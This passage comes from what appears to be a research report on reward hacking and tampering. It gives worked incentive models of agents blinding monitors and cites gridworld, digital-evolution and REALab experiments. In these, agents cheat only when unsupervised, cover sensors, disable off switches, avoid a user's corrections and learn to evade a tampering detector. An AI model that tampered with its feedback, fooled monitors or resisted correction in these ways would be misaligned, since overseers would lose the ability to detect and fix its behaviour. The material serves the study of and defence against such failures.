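Tampering benefits the agent once P exceeds c/(dq), or about 4.4, because it then reduces the average penalty by more than the c points the agent gives up to tamper. Honest work becomes the best choice only above P = (G − H − c)/(d(1 − q)) = 80. If the agent couldn't tamper, honest work would be best above P = (G − H)/d = 12. A designer who didn't know about the tampering might set the penalty at 20 to be safe, but the agent would still hack and tamper, earning an average of 7 points.

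If q = 1, the agent can switch the penalty off completely, for instance by rewriting an unprotected program. Hacking with tampering is then worth 8 points whatever the penalty, so no penalty deters it. If a lock leaves the agent only unreliable ways to tamper, q falls below 1 and a large enough penalty deters hacking. Each of the two hypotheses from the first section is therefore right for some penalties. Locking the program makes the agent honest if the penalty is above 80, but if it is between 4.4 and 80, the agent keeps hacking and interferes with the monitor instead.

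The designer can also lower the penalty needed for honest work by changing something else:

| Change to the example | Honest work is best above |
|---|---|
| None | P = 80 |
| Tampering costs 4 instead of 2 | P = 40 |
| Tampering costs 6 | P = 12 |
| Tampering blocks the penalty half the time | P = 16 |
| The monitor detects every open hack | P = 40 |
| Honest work returns 6 instead of 4 | P = 40 |
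| Honest work returns 8 | P = 4 |

No penalty makes tampering the best choice unless c is less than q(G − H), which is 5.4 here. This is why the threshold returns to 12 when c is 6. If one act of tampering blinds the monitor for ten runs, c falls to 0.2 points per run, and the penalty must then exceed 116 to make honest work the best choice.

### When the monitor also flags honest work

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work. Honest work is then worth 4 − 0.05P, while hacking with tampering is still worth 8 − 0.05P. Hacking with tampering stays 4 points ahead at every P, because both are now penalised equally often. If tampering were impossible, the same false alarms would only slightly raise the penalty needed to make honest work the better choice, from 12 to 13.3.

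In general, if a monitor has a false-alarm rate f, a larger penalty favours honest work over hidden hacking only if f is less than d(1 − q), the rate at which the penalty still reaches an agent that tampers. That rate falls as the agent gets better at tampering, so a monitor that once worked can become useless even if its false-alarm rate stays the same.

False alarms also give an honest agent a reason to tamper. If tampering blocks wrongful penalties as well as deserved ones, then honest work with tampering is worth

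H − c − f(1 − q)P = 2 − 0.005P

At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, blinding the monitor and working honestly beats honest work without tampering once the penalty P exceeds about 44, and it beats every other choice once P exceeds about 133. A very large penalty would therefore stop the hacking, but the agent would still blind the monitor.

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the agent does best by working honestly and not tampering when the penalty is between 100 and about 222. Below 100 it hacks and tampers, and above about 222 it works honestly but still tampers. This range narrows as the false-alarm rate rises, and above about 1.8 per cent no penalty in the example makes the agent both work honestly and leave the monitor alone. Experiments would be needed to find out how much monitor errors affect training in practice.

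### Agents that don't know the odds

All these thresholds apply to an agent that compares its options before acting, knows the probabilities and cares only about the average return, but a learning agent may do none of these things.

An agent that has never discovered tampering chooses only between open hacking and honest work. With a penalty of 20, it works honestly, but its clean record doesn't show what it would do if it knew it could tamper. Once it discovers tampering, a hidden hack is worth 7 points and honest work is worth 4, although the penalty and the monitor haven't changed.

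An agent that learns the odds from experience may get them wrong. At P = 100, honest work is the better choice because one hidden hack in 20 incurs a 100-point penalty. But there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten hidden hacks in a row will go unpenalised, and an agent with only that experience would value a hidden hack at 8 points instead of 3.

The penalty needed to deter tampering also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent gives every point of penalty double weight, honest work becomes the best option when P is above 40 instead of 80. GRPO, by contrast, gives large penalties too little weight, because it doesn't account for how far a penalised hack falls below the honest answers in its group. If one answer in a group of four hacks and tampers while the other three are honest, and there are no false alarms, then for any P above 4 the hack's advantage is −1.73 when the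 penalty registers and +1.73 when it doesn't. Since the penalty registers only once in 20 attempts, the average advantage is about +1.56, whether P is 5 or 500.

As long as tampering is too rare for one group to contain two tampering answers, GRPO makes it more common, even at penalties far above 80. On average, training would make tampering less common only if the penalty registered more than half the time. For this kind of learner, improving detection can reduce tampering when increasing the penalty does not.

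### Fines and avoidance in the economics of crime

Economists have studied the same problem with human offenders, who can hide evidence or otherwise avoid fines. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) draws hypotheses about reward hacking from theories of crime, without claiming that machines are offenders. Although the comparison has limits, economic models of deterrence can also suggest hypotheses, because they show what happens when someone can respond to a larger penalty by hiding.

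*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend resources on lowering their chance of being caught. If they couldn't do this, setting very high fines and catching few people would be a simple, cheap way to deter crime.

Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, build on Malik's model. An offender facing a fine s chooses how much to spend on avoidance, x, so as to minimise

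p(e, x)s + x

where p is the probability of detection and e is the effort the authorities put into enforcement. The offender keeps spending until one more unit of avoidance saves exactly one unit of expected fine. With a larger fine, each reduction in the chance of detection saves more, so for a given level of enforcement the offender spends more on avoidance.

A larger fine still leaves offenders worse off, even after they adjust their spending on avoidance, so fewer people find the offence worthwhile. In Friehe and Miceli's model, crime can rise only if the authorities respond by reducing enforcement, which they may do if avoidance makes enforcement less productive.

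The same is true in the hacking agent example. Without false alarms, honest work is always worth 4 points, and a larger penalty never makes hacking more valuable. So raising P can't turn an honest agent into a hacking one as long as the monitor stays the same. But suppose the designer sets P at 100, sees no hacks and halves the detection rate to save money. A hidden hack is then worth 5.5 points, more than honest work, so the agent starts hacking.

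The record of detected hacks could encourage such a mistake. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) shows that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests when offenders invest in avoiding detection. In the worked example, raising the penalty from 4 to 5 cuts the number of penalised hacks by nine tenths because the agent begins to tamper, but it hacks in every run at either penalty.

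*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) concludes, more pessimistically, that heavier punishment or enforcement may increase crime when offenders can avoid punishment. A small change to this report's own worked example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the agent can hack up to twice in a run. The first hack gains 6 points over honest work and the second gains 1 more. A single act of tampering still loses the agent 2 points, but it protects both hacks. With a penalty of 2.2, the agent hacks once without tampering, because a second hack would gain 1 point and add an expected penalty of 1.1. With a penalty of 3, the agent does better to tamper, and it also commits the second hack because the same tampering covers it.

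Here, a larger penalty doubles the number of hacks even though the detection system and the penalty program stay the same. The result depends on one act of tampering covering several offences. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) describe a related effect in price-fixing cartels, where a higher fine can lead firms to conceal more and overcharge customers by more. In their model, this happens only when a leniency programme is in force, so it doesn't show that higher penalties have this effect in general.

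As an alternative to larger fines, Nussim and Tabbach also consider better legal opportunities, which they find reduce both crime and avoidance. For an agent, this corresponds to making honest work more rewarding. In the worked example, tampering is never the best choice when honest work returns 8 points. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare punishing avoidance afterwards with making it more expensive beforehand, for example through a tax. They find that making it more expensive, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid. For a designer, the equivalent would be making the monitor harder to reach. A separate penalty for tampering could also help, but only if the agent can't block it by the same act.

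### Moral hazard and more capable agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply another economic model, moral hazard, in which an employer measures only some parts of a job and the worker neglects the rest. In their version, an agent divides limited effort between several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than what the designer wants, drives the agent's behaviour.

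They prove that such an agent puts too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out. Suppose a task has two equally important qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only clarity. If λ = 0.5 and the evaluation gives clarity its proper weight, the agent values clarity twice as much as accuracy. If each quality also grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on clarity, although an even split would be best. A penalty on what the monitor already measures doesn't correct this.

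The proof assumes the evaluation is fixed, so it concerns hacking without tampering. Wang and Huang offer only a conjecture about agents that degrade the evaluation itself. They assume that an agent can make its work harder to assess without touching the evaluator's code. A weak agent has better uses for its effort, but as capability grows, extra effort on the task brings smaller gains. Above some threshold, the agent would gain more by spending part of its effort on weakening the evaluation. The designer might then get worse results from a more capable agent.

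Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved the threshold exists in general. They also assume that evaluation coverage never grows as agents become more capable, an assumption that could fail if the evaluators improve at the same rate. Still, the worked example has a threshold of the same kind. An agent that must give up 6 points to blind the monitor never gains by doing so, while one that must give up only 2 points gains at any penalty between 4.4 and 80.

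### Do trained agents seek reward?

Wang and Huang require only that the agent behave as if it were maximising something. A trained agent might not behave that way in an unfamiliar situation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) observes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, and that a causal diagram alone doesn't show whether it does. An agent could therefore gain a lot from tampering yet have no tendency to do it.

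*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner calls such an agent a reward optimiser and defines it as one that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

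In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because its training has reinforced decisions about rubbish, not the button. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing it, since doing so could change the robot into something that no longer tidies up.

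Turner argues that selecting for high reward needn't produce an agent that wants reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. This is a reply to the objection that, because training selects for high reward, a policy of doing whatever brings reward should eventually beat a policy of tidying up. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't prove that it would, because they assume a learner that explores thoroughly enough to find every source of reward. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

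Turner's argument weakens the prediction that every sufficiently capable agent will plan to tamper, but training could still reinforce tampering once it occurs. He accepts that if the robot pressed the button while exploring early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences. Similarly, the rats in the brain-stimulation experiments could learn to press the pedal by pressing it accidentally and receiving the current, without understanding the electrode.

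How soon an agent learns to tamper depends on how often it tampers by chance. If it does so once in a million runs, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of tampering at all in 100,000 runs of training. In an ordinary policy-gradient method, each success raises the probability of a rare action by roughly the same percentage, so an action that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to double in frequency. A penalty that quickly discourages open hacking can therefore keep an agent behaving as intended for a long time, even if the agent would gain by tampering.

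A language model may not need to discover tampering by accident. Its training before reinforcement learning includes text about rewards, tests and monitors, so it can come up with a way to tamper in one of its first attempts. This doesn't show that the model will want reward for its own sake. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how this earlier training changes the argument.

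An agent could also tamper without wanting reward. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control over the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Such an agent would care about how much a penalty would change its policy through training, not about the lost points themselves, so a penalty with a larger effect on training would give it a stronger reason to tamper.

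## What have experiments with small agents shown?

In a small simulated world, an experimenter can detect hacking and tampering by comparing the agent's reward with a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Most experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2020 and used neural networks that started with no knowledge of their world. They show which behaviour training reinforces once an agent has found it by trial and error. A language model may not need that search, so the experiments don't show how soon one would start to tamper.

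### A penalty that depends on who is watching

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grids for testing whether agents behave safely. By default, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the run. Each run lasts at most 100 steps.

In the absent-supervisor grid, the shortest route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts 30 points in both cases, because the designer wants the agent to take the long way round every time.

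The agent can observe whether the supervisor's penalty for taking the shortcut applies, but it can't edit the penalty, lower its weight or send the supervisor away. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C learns from the actions its current policy takes, while Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, can also learn from stored experience collected under older policies. Both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

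The paper presents the scores as learning curves, but the reward rules fix the gap between average reward and average hidden score. An agent that uses the shortcut only when unsupervised never receives the penalty but loses 30 hidden points in half of its runs, so its average hidden score is 15 points below its average reward. Because the curves leave out the worst-performing quarter of the 20 training runs, they describe agents that learned well and don't show how often agents in general would cheat.

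Hiding the supervisor's presence would discourage the shortcut, but a larger penalty wouldn't, because the agent already avoids the tile when the penalty applies. An agent that couldn't tell whether anyone was watching would lose an average of 15 points each time it crossed the tile, so the shortcut would be worth taking only if it saved more than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. They also suggest penalising any statistical link between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, but they test neither idea. They compare the problem to the scandal over diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

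### Covering the sensor and disabling the switch

In the tomato grid, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. Each watered tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Stepping into the cell that holds a bucket is input tampering, because the bucket covers the agent's head and makes every tomato look watered without changing the tomatoes themselves.

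Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. At a drying rate of 3 per cent per step, half of the untended tomatoes are dry after about 23 steps. An agent that spent all 100 steps of a run under the bucket would receive the maximum reward at every step, but only about 5 per cent of the tomatoes that started wet would still be wet at the end.

The test could be called unfair, because an agent that learns only from this reward can't know whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious device, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once. Leike and colleagues raise this problem and answer that designers will make similar mistakes in real systems, and that some learning methods can cope with them. For example, an agent that also learns about a state's reward while it is in a different state can compare the two reports and discard a corrupted one.

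A third grid shows that the learning algorithm matters as well as the reward. The agent has to pass through a tile that freezes it half the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing 1 point per step until the run ends. The agent can take a longer route to press a button that disables the freezing. A2C learned to press the button, although this changed the results by only 4 points. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted for Q-learning.

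### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

Evasion of this kind can occur without a reward or a learning algorithm. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself sooner. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from getting faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

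The organisms could not switch off the deletion, which is about as harsh as a penalty can be. Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster from then on. Ofria kept deletion as the penalty throughout and finally solved the problem by improving only the detection. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in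 real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The organisms did not plan this evasion. The test removed mutants that copied quickly during it, which allowed mutants that copied quickly only outside it to survive. A penalty can affect a policy in the same way during training, by weakening only the versions of a behaviour that the monitor detects. The case is an anecdote, so it can't establish how common such evasion is, but it does show that evasion can develop without any understanding of the test.

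*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a case of tampering with the channel. Researchers were evolving programs to reproduce target files, and scored each program by how far its output differed from them. One program deleted the target files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

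Instead of relying on larger penalties or better detection, some researchers have tried to remove the agent's reason to tamper. One design, current-reward-function optimisation, changes how a planning agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary planner predicts the rewards it will receive, including any from a reward function that it has altered along the way. The modified agent proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the reward function in force now.
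2. It predicts the states to which each possible plan would lead.
3. It scores all those states with the present reward function, even if the plan would change that function.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process with whatever reward function is in force at the next step.

Everitt and colleagues express the difference in two sums. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, the two agents maximise

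ordinary planner: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

modified planner: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where both sums run over the future steps t. Suppose each rock in the goal area costs 1 point per step, and a plan would reverse that setting and then leave two rocks there for ten steps. The ordinary planner values those ten steps at +20 points, and the modified planner values them at −20. The agent is still able to delete the penalty, but it gains nothing by doing so.

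In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where a movable word determines which objects earn a reward. The designer wants diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks, so an agent gets the most reward by pushing the word to make rocks count and then collecting them. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. The modified agent did not tamper. It received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

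The agent in this experiment learned two value functions instead of simulating plans. One predicted the number of rocks in the goal area and the other the number of diamonds, and the agent acted on whichever matched the word's current position. Pushing the word did not raise the diamond estimate, so training gave the agent no reason to push it. If the agent pushed the word by accident, however, it would switch to collecting rocks. The method also needs a separate value function for each possible objective, which is easy with two kinds of object but would be hard in an open-ended task.

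There is a further choice about how the agent treats its own future behaviour. After a change to the reward function, the agent will pursue the new function, which may undo what it was doing before. Everitt and colleagues work out what ideal agents would do in their original grid, where the program starts by wrongly rewarding rocks and a user can correct it:

- An agent that takes its future change of behaviour into account has a reason to prevent the change. It avoids both the user and the tiles that alter the reward, and goes on collecting rocks.
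- An agent that plans as if it would always follow the present function has no reason either to alter the function or to protect it. It lets the user correct the program and then collects diamonds.

An agent that looks ahead would leave a penalty in place, but it would also stop the designer from removing a mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the penalty, which would fit Rainbow's indifference to the off switch.

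The proof assumes that the agent can look up its reward function and that the function doesn't otherwise affect the world. If other people could read the function, for instance, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The design also doesn't prevent input tampering, because the current reward function may rate false observations as highly as real success.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Such an agent would go to the user early, because it needs the information, and would gain nothing by replacing a correction with one it knew to be false. But the designer has to specify in advance how corrections relate to the goal, including corrections the agent may have corrupted. The agent might also get information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

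### Rejecting experience that would teach a hack

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea of judging changes by present values to ordinary learning agents. The method filters the agent's experience before the agent learns from it. When a step brings a reward that differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the original agent's reward model and value function to estimate how well each copy would do. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the method discards that experience.

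In the absent-supervisor grid, for example, the agent first trains with the supervisor always present, so it learns to predict a penalty whenever it steps on the yellow tile. In the full version, it sometimes steps on the tile unsupervised and receives no penalty. This differs from the reward model's prediction and triggers the check. The copy that learns from the event uses the tile more often, but the original reward model still penalizes it for doing so, and the program rejects the experience. The penalty learned under constant supervision therefore continues to affect the agent when the supervisor is absent.

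Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter on the absent-supervisor, tomato and rocks-and-diamonds grids, a new grid, and three simulated robots, with ten training runs per task. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the reward for a diamond stays at +1. Agents without the filter hacked the reward, while agents with it performed about as well on the true reward as agents trained directly on it.

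The method needs some initial experience without hacks. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues obtained it by removing the bucket or the switch, or by keeping the supervisor present. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. In the new grid, 300 steps of safe training were enough in every run, but without any, the filter made no difference. The tomato grid also required a model of the world that tracked the real state of the plants. Without one, the program would have evaluated both copies using the false picture from the bucket.

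In the new grid, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but one cell at the bottom gives an unintended 5 points, and an agent that keeps returning to it pushes the box down. In one variant, the program kept each rejected experience but replaced its reward with a large negative number. This protected the agent less well than discarding the experience. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the punished examples accumulated in the agent's memory and discouraged the test copies from trying the hack. The copies then behaved alike, so the check could no longer detect later experiences that would teach the hack.

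Opryshko and colleagues also examined a common type of penalty that keeps an agent close to a trusted policy. The designer subtracts a weight λ times a measure of how far the new policy departs from the trusted one. If λ is too small, hacking still scores best, and if it is too large, the agent does best by not improving at all. For each set of trained policies, they calculated whether any λ would rank the intended behaviour above both alternatives. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, no λ did so in any of the ten runs, under either of two distance measures. In the absent-supervisor grid, a suitable λ existed in 40 to 100 per cent of the runs, depending on the distance measure and how much randomness they added to the policies.

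If the filter's estimates of the true return are always within ε of the correct value, accepting an experience can provably make the trained copy at most 2ε worse than the copy without it. This bound applies to one decision at a time, so many small losses could still add up. The bound also gives little protection if the agent's first reward model already values the wrong thing. For example, an agent that had learned early on to value speed boosts in a boat race would accept experience that taught it to collect boosts instead of finishing.

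### Feedback made of movable blocks

In all these grids, the designer decides in advance which tile or switch corrupts the reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator in which tampering happens through simulated physics. The agent gets its feedback from pairs of blocks in the same room, reading the distance between the blocks in a pair along one axis.

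At each step, the supervisor's program sets this number by moving one block, the offset block, to where it would belong if the other block, the base, had never moved. If the agent pushes the offset block, only the next reading changes, because the program then puts the block back in place, but pushing the base makes every later reading wrong by the same amount.

In a task called Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting it ends the run. The best plan is to gather the small apples before opening the door. An agent trained on readings that depended on the positions of blocks ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and moved them, because moving a block changed the reading far more than collecting an apple did.

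Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the number the program wrote with the number the agent read. This measure can't distinguish deliberate interference from an accidental knock, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The simulator also assumes that the supervisor's feedback is accurate until something disturbs the blocks, so it tests for tampering but not for hacks that exploit a badly written reward.

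### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this simulator in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to test a way of making tampering unrewarding. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action would be in the present situation, including its later consequences. Since the judgement already covers those consequences, the agent only tries to get the highest approval at each step. It has no reason to spend ten steps walking to a block to tamper on the eleventh. But an agent that is already next to a block can still gain by moving it.

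Decoupling removes that gain. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. It then uses the answer to adjust the probability of the action it asked about.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for the tampering action, but tampering adds 10 to whatever number the agent reads next. An ordinary approval agent asks about the action it takes, so it reads 1 after honest work and 10 after tampering, and it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that chooses each action half the time gets these readings:

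| Action the agent asks about | Reading if it acted honestly | Reading if it tampered | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest action | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering action | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the honest action stays 1 point ahead. The general proof uses the same fact that made a constant penalty useless in training. If δ is the approval of the action k that the agent asked about, and c is the corruption caused by the action it took, the average update is proportional to

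E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is 0, so the corruption doesn't change the average update.

Q-learning needs an additional correction. As its policy changes during training, it sometimes prefers to tamper, and during those periods it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so its questions about tampering tend to get inflated answers. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making updates larger for questions the agent was unlikely to ask. In the two-action example, decoupled Q-learning preferred the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction and 15 of 100 without it. Ordinary approval learning did so in none.

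In Unlock Door, they counted a run as tampering if the written and observed numbers ever differed by more than 10:

| Agent | Runs with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
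| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure feedback, with the same penalty | 2% | 14.4 |

An agent with secure feedback gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. Decoupling cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients. The larger drop from standard learning to approval is harder to interpret, because the approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which gave much better guidance than the standard agent had.

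Each figure averages only two training runs, although Uesato and colleagues report little variation except among the standard agents. They also generated 1,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80 per cent of the supervisor's own return in all of them, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35 per cent. In another apple-collecting task, where the supervisor's approval already discouraged tampering, every approval agent tampered in 3 per cent of runs or fewer, so decoupling gave no further benefit.

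### A penalty for tampering, sent through the same blocks

The experiment with the tampering penalty comes closest to directly testing the two rival hypotheses. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, then subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering. The penalty reached the agent through the movable blocks, so an agent could offset it by continuing to tamper. To prevent this, they ended the run whenever the estimated probability passed 50 per cent.

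The detector caught every run with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to get past it. This agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, instead of moving one block straight to a useful position. In 46 per cent of runs, it tampered without triggering the detector. It tampered in 84 per cent of runs overall, compared with 78 per cent for standard agents, so the penalty did not reduce tampering. The difference is not a clear increase either, because the standard agents varied by 20 percentage points between training runs.

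With secure feedback, the same penalty lowered the rate of disturbed blocks from 6 to 2 per cent and hardly affected the return. The penalty worked when the agent had nothing to gain from tampering and failed when the gain was large. Uesato and colleagues warn that a designer who sees detected tampering fall during training might conclude that the agent has stopped tampering, when it has only learned to avoid detection. They recommend combining a detector with a learning method that doesn't reward the tampering it misses.

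Decoupled approval offers that protection only if tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and think it doesn't strictly hold even in their simulator, though the method worked there. The assumption fails for actions that raise approval of those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that addictive games are good for them. The user would then approve more strongly of suggesting games, but not of anything else the assistant might ask about, so training would reinforce the persuasion if the assistant often asked about it too. The method also requires a supervisor who can judge actions that never happen. If the supervisor wrongly approves of a hack, training will still reinforce it.

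## What happens when an agent can adjust how strongly it feels a penalty?

Agents that blind a sensor or move a block change the feedback before it reaches them. An agent could also leave the feedback intact and change the penalty's weight, which pain research calls its gain. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer's program adjusts this weight, but an agent's own learning could also adjust it. Here, an agent "feels" a penalty strongly if the penalty has a large effect on its choices, whether or not anything hurts.

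### Two ways to set the weight

Suppose a shortcut pays 5 points and does 8 points of damage, while a safe route pays 1 point and does none. If the agent gives damage a weight of w, it scores the shortcut as 5 − 8w and the safe route as 1. The true values count the damage in full, and they are −3 for the shortcut and 1 for the safe route.

| Weight w | Agent's score for the shortcut | Agent's choice | True value of that choice |
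|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | Safe route | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Safe route | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | Shortcut | −3 |
| 0 | 5 | Shortcut | −3 |

An agent that wants the highest score and can choose w, the weight on its penalty, sets w to 0 and takes the shortcut. If an outside process instead chooses w by the true value of the agent's actions, it keeps w above 0.5, because at any lower weight the agent takes the shortcut, which produces a loss of 3 instead of a gain of 1. In both cases, the agent takes the route that scores best at its current weight. The outcomes differ because w is chosen to maximize the agent's score in the first case and the true value in the second.

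The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. Suppose training adjusts w in whatever direction raises the average score. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its average penalty is 8pw, so the push on w is −8p. If the agent never took the shortcut, w would not change. But if exploration leads it to take the shortcut in 2 per cent of runs, then with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.016 per run, from 1 to 0.5 in about 31 runs. The agent then prefers the shortcut and takes it in 98 per cent of runs, so the designer would see a careful agent suddenly become reckless. Unless something stops the weight at zero, the next update makes it negative, and the agent then earns points for doing damage.

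Judging the weight by true outcomes doesn't always determine its exact value. In the example, 0.6 works as well as 6. A second shortcut that earns a reward of 5 and does only 2 points of damage would narrow the range, because the agent should take it but will only do so if w is below 2. Maass (2026) proves in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* a general version of this for a simple model of pain. Any gain within a certain range leads to the best behaviour when the agent has to choose between two fixed actions, but only one gain is right when it can vary how much harmful work it does. A lower gain protects the agent too little and a higher one makes it give up work worth doing, so a designer who locks the weight at the wrong value makes one of these errors permanent.

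### A body that learns how much an injury should hurt

Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, trained a pain gain in both ways. The simulated body has a shared energy reserve, tissue at several locations, and receptors that fire when tissue is injured. Activity refills the reserve but also strains the injury, and repairing tissue uses up energy. The gain at location i multiplies the activity there by a factor Gᵢ:

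log Gᵢ = a rᵢ + b Σ rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the receptor signal at that location, and the sum is over the whole body. A negative a makes the body guard the injured part, and a negative b makes the whole body rest.

In Balduzzi's theory, a feeling is bad to the extent that internal signals lower the body's overall responsiveness, which is lowest at death. An injury therefore hurts more when the gain suppresses more activity. The theory also implies that the simulation feels nothing, because the computer running it doesn't sustain itself. The training results don't depend on whether the theory is right.

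The first training objective added up, over time, the quantity

log( m(E) ‖h ⊙ k‖ )

where m(E) rises with the energy reserve E, h is the condition of the tissue at each location, and k is how much each location contributes. The gain doesn't appear in this formula, so changing it helps only if the reserve or the tissue ends up in better condition. At the default cost of repair, both a and b became negative. The body felt the injury more strongly than an untrained body did, and lost less tissue. When repairs cost more energy, the body learned to rest more and the injury hurt more. Training was free to reduce the pain to nothing, and it increased it.

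The second objective included the gain, so a rise in activity itself counted as a success. The body learned to become more active everywhere when injured. The injury felt good at first, and the body's running total of good and bad feeling rose. But the reserve soon collapsed, the tissue was lost, and the total fell far below that of the other bodies. The simulation limited a and b to values between −3 and 3, and b reached the limit. The gain had turned damage into a reward, like the weight in the example that passes zero, and Balduzzi calls this body a wirehead.

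Both bodies were equally free to change the gain, so that freedom alone doesn't lead an agent to mute its pain. The freedom did harm only when the training objective included the signal that the gain controlled. Balduzzi cautions that the model is far from biology and that its results matter only qualitatively.

In an earlier version, Balduzzi set the gain by hand to a fixed value, which made the injury worse. The gain suppressed activity everywhere and so weakened the reflex that pulled the injured part away from harm. As a result, the body lost more tissue.

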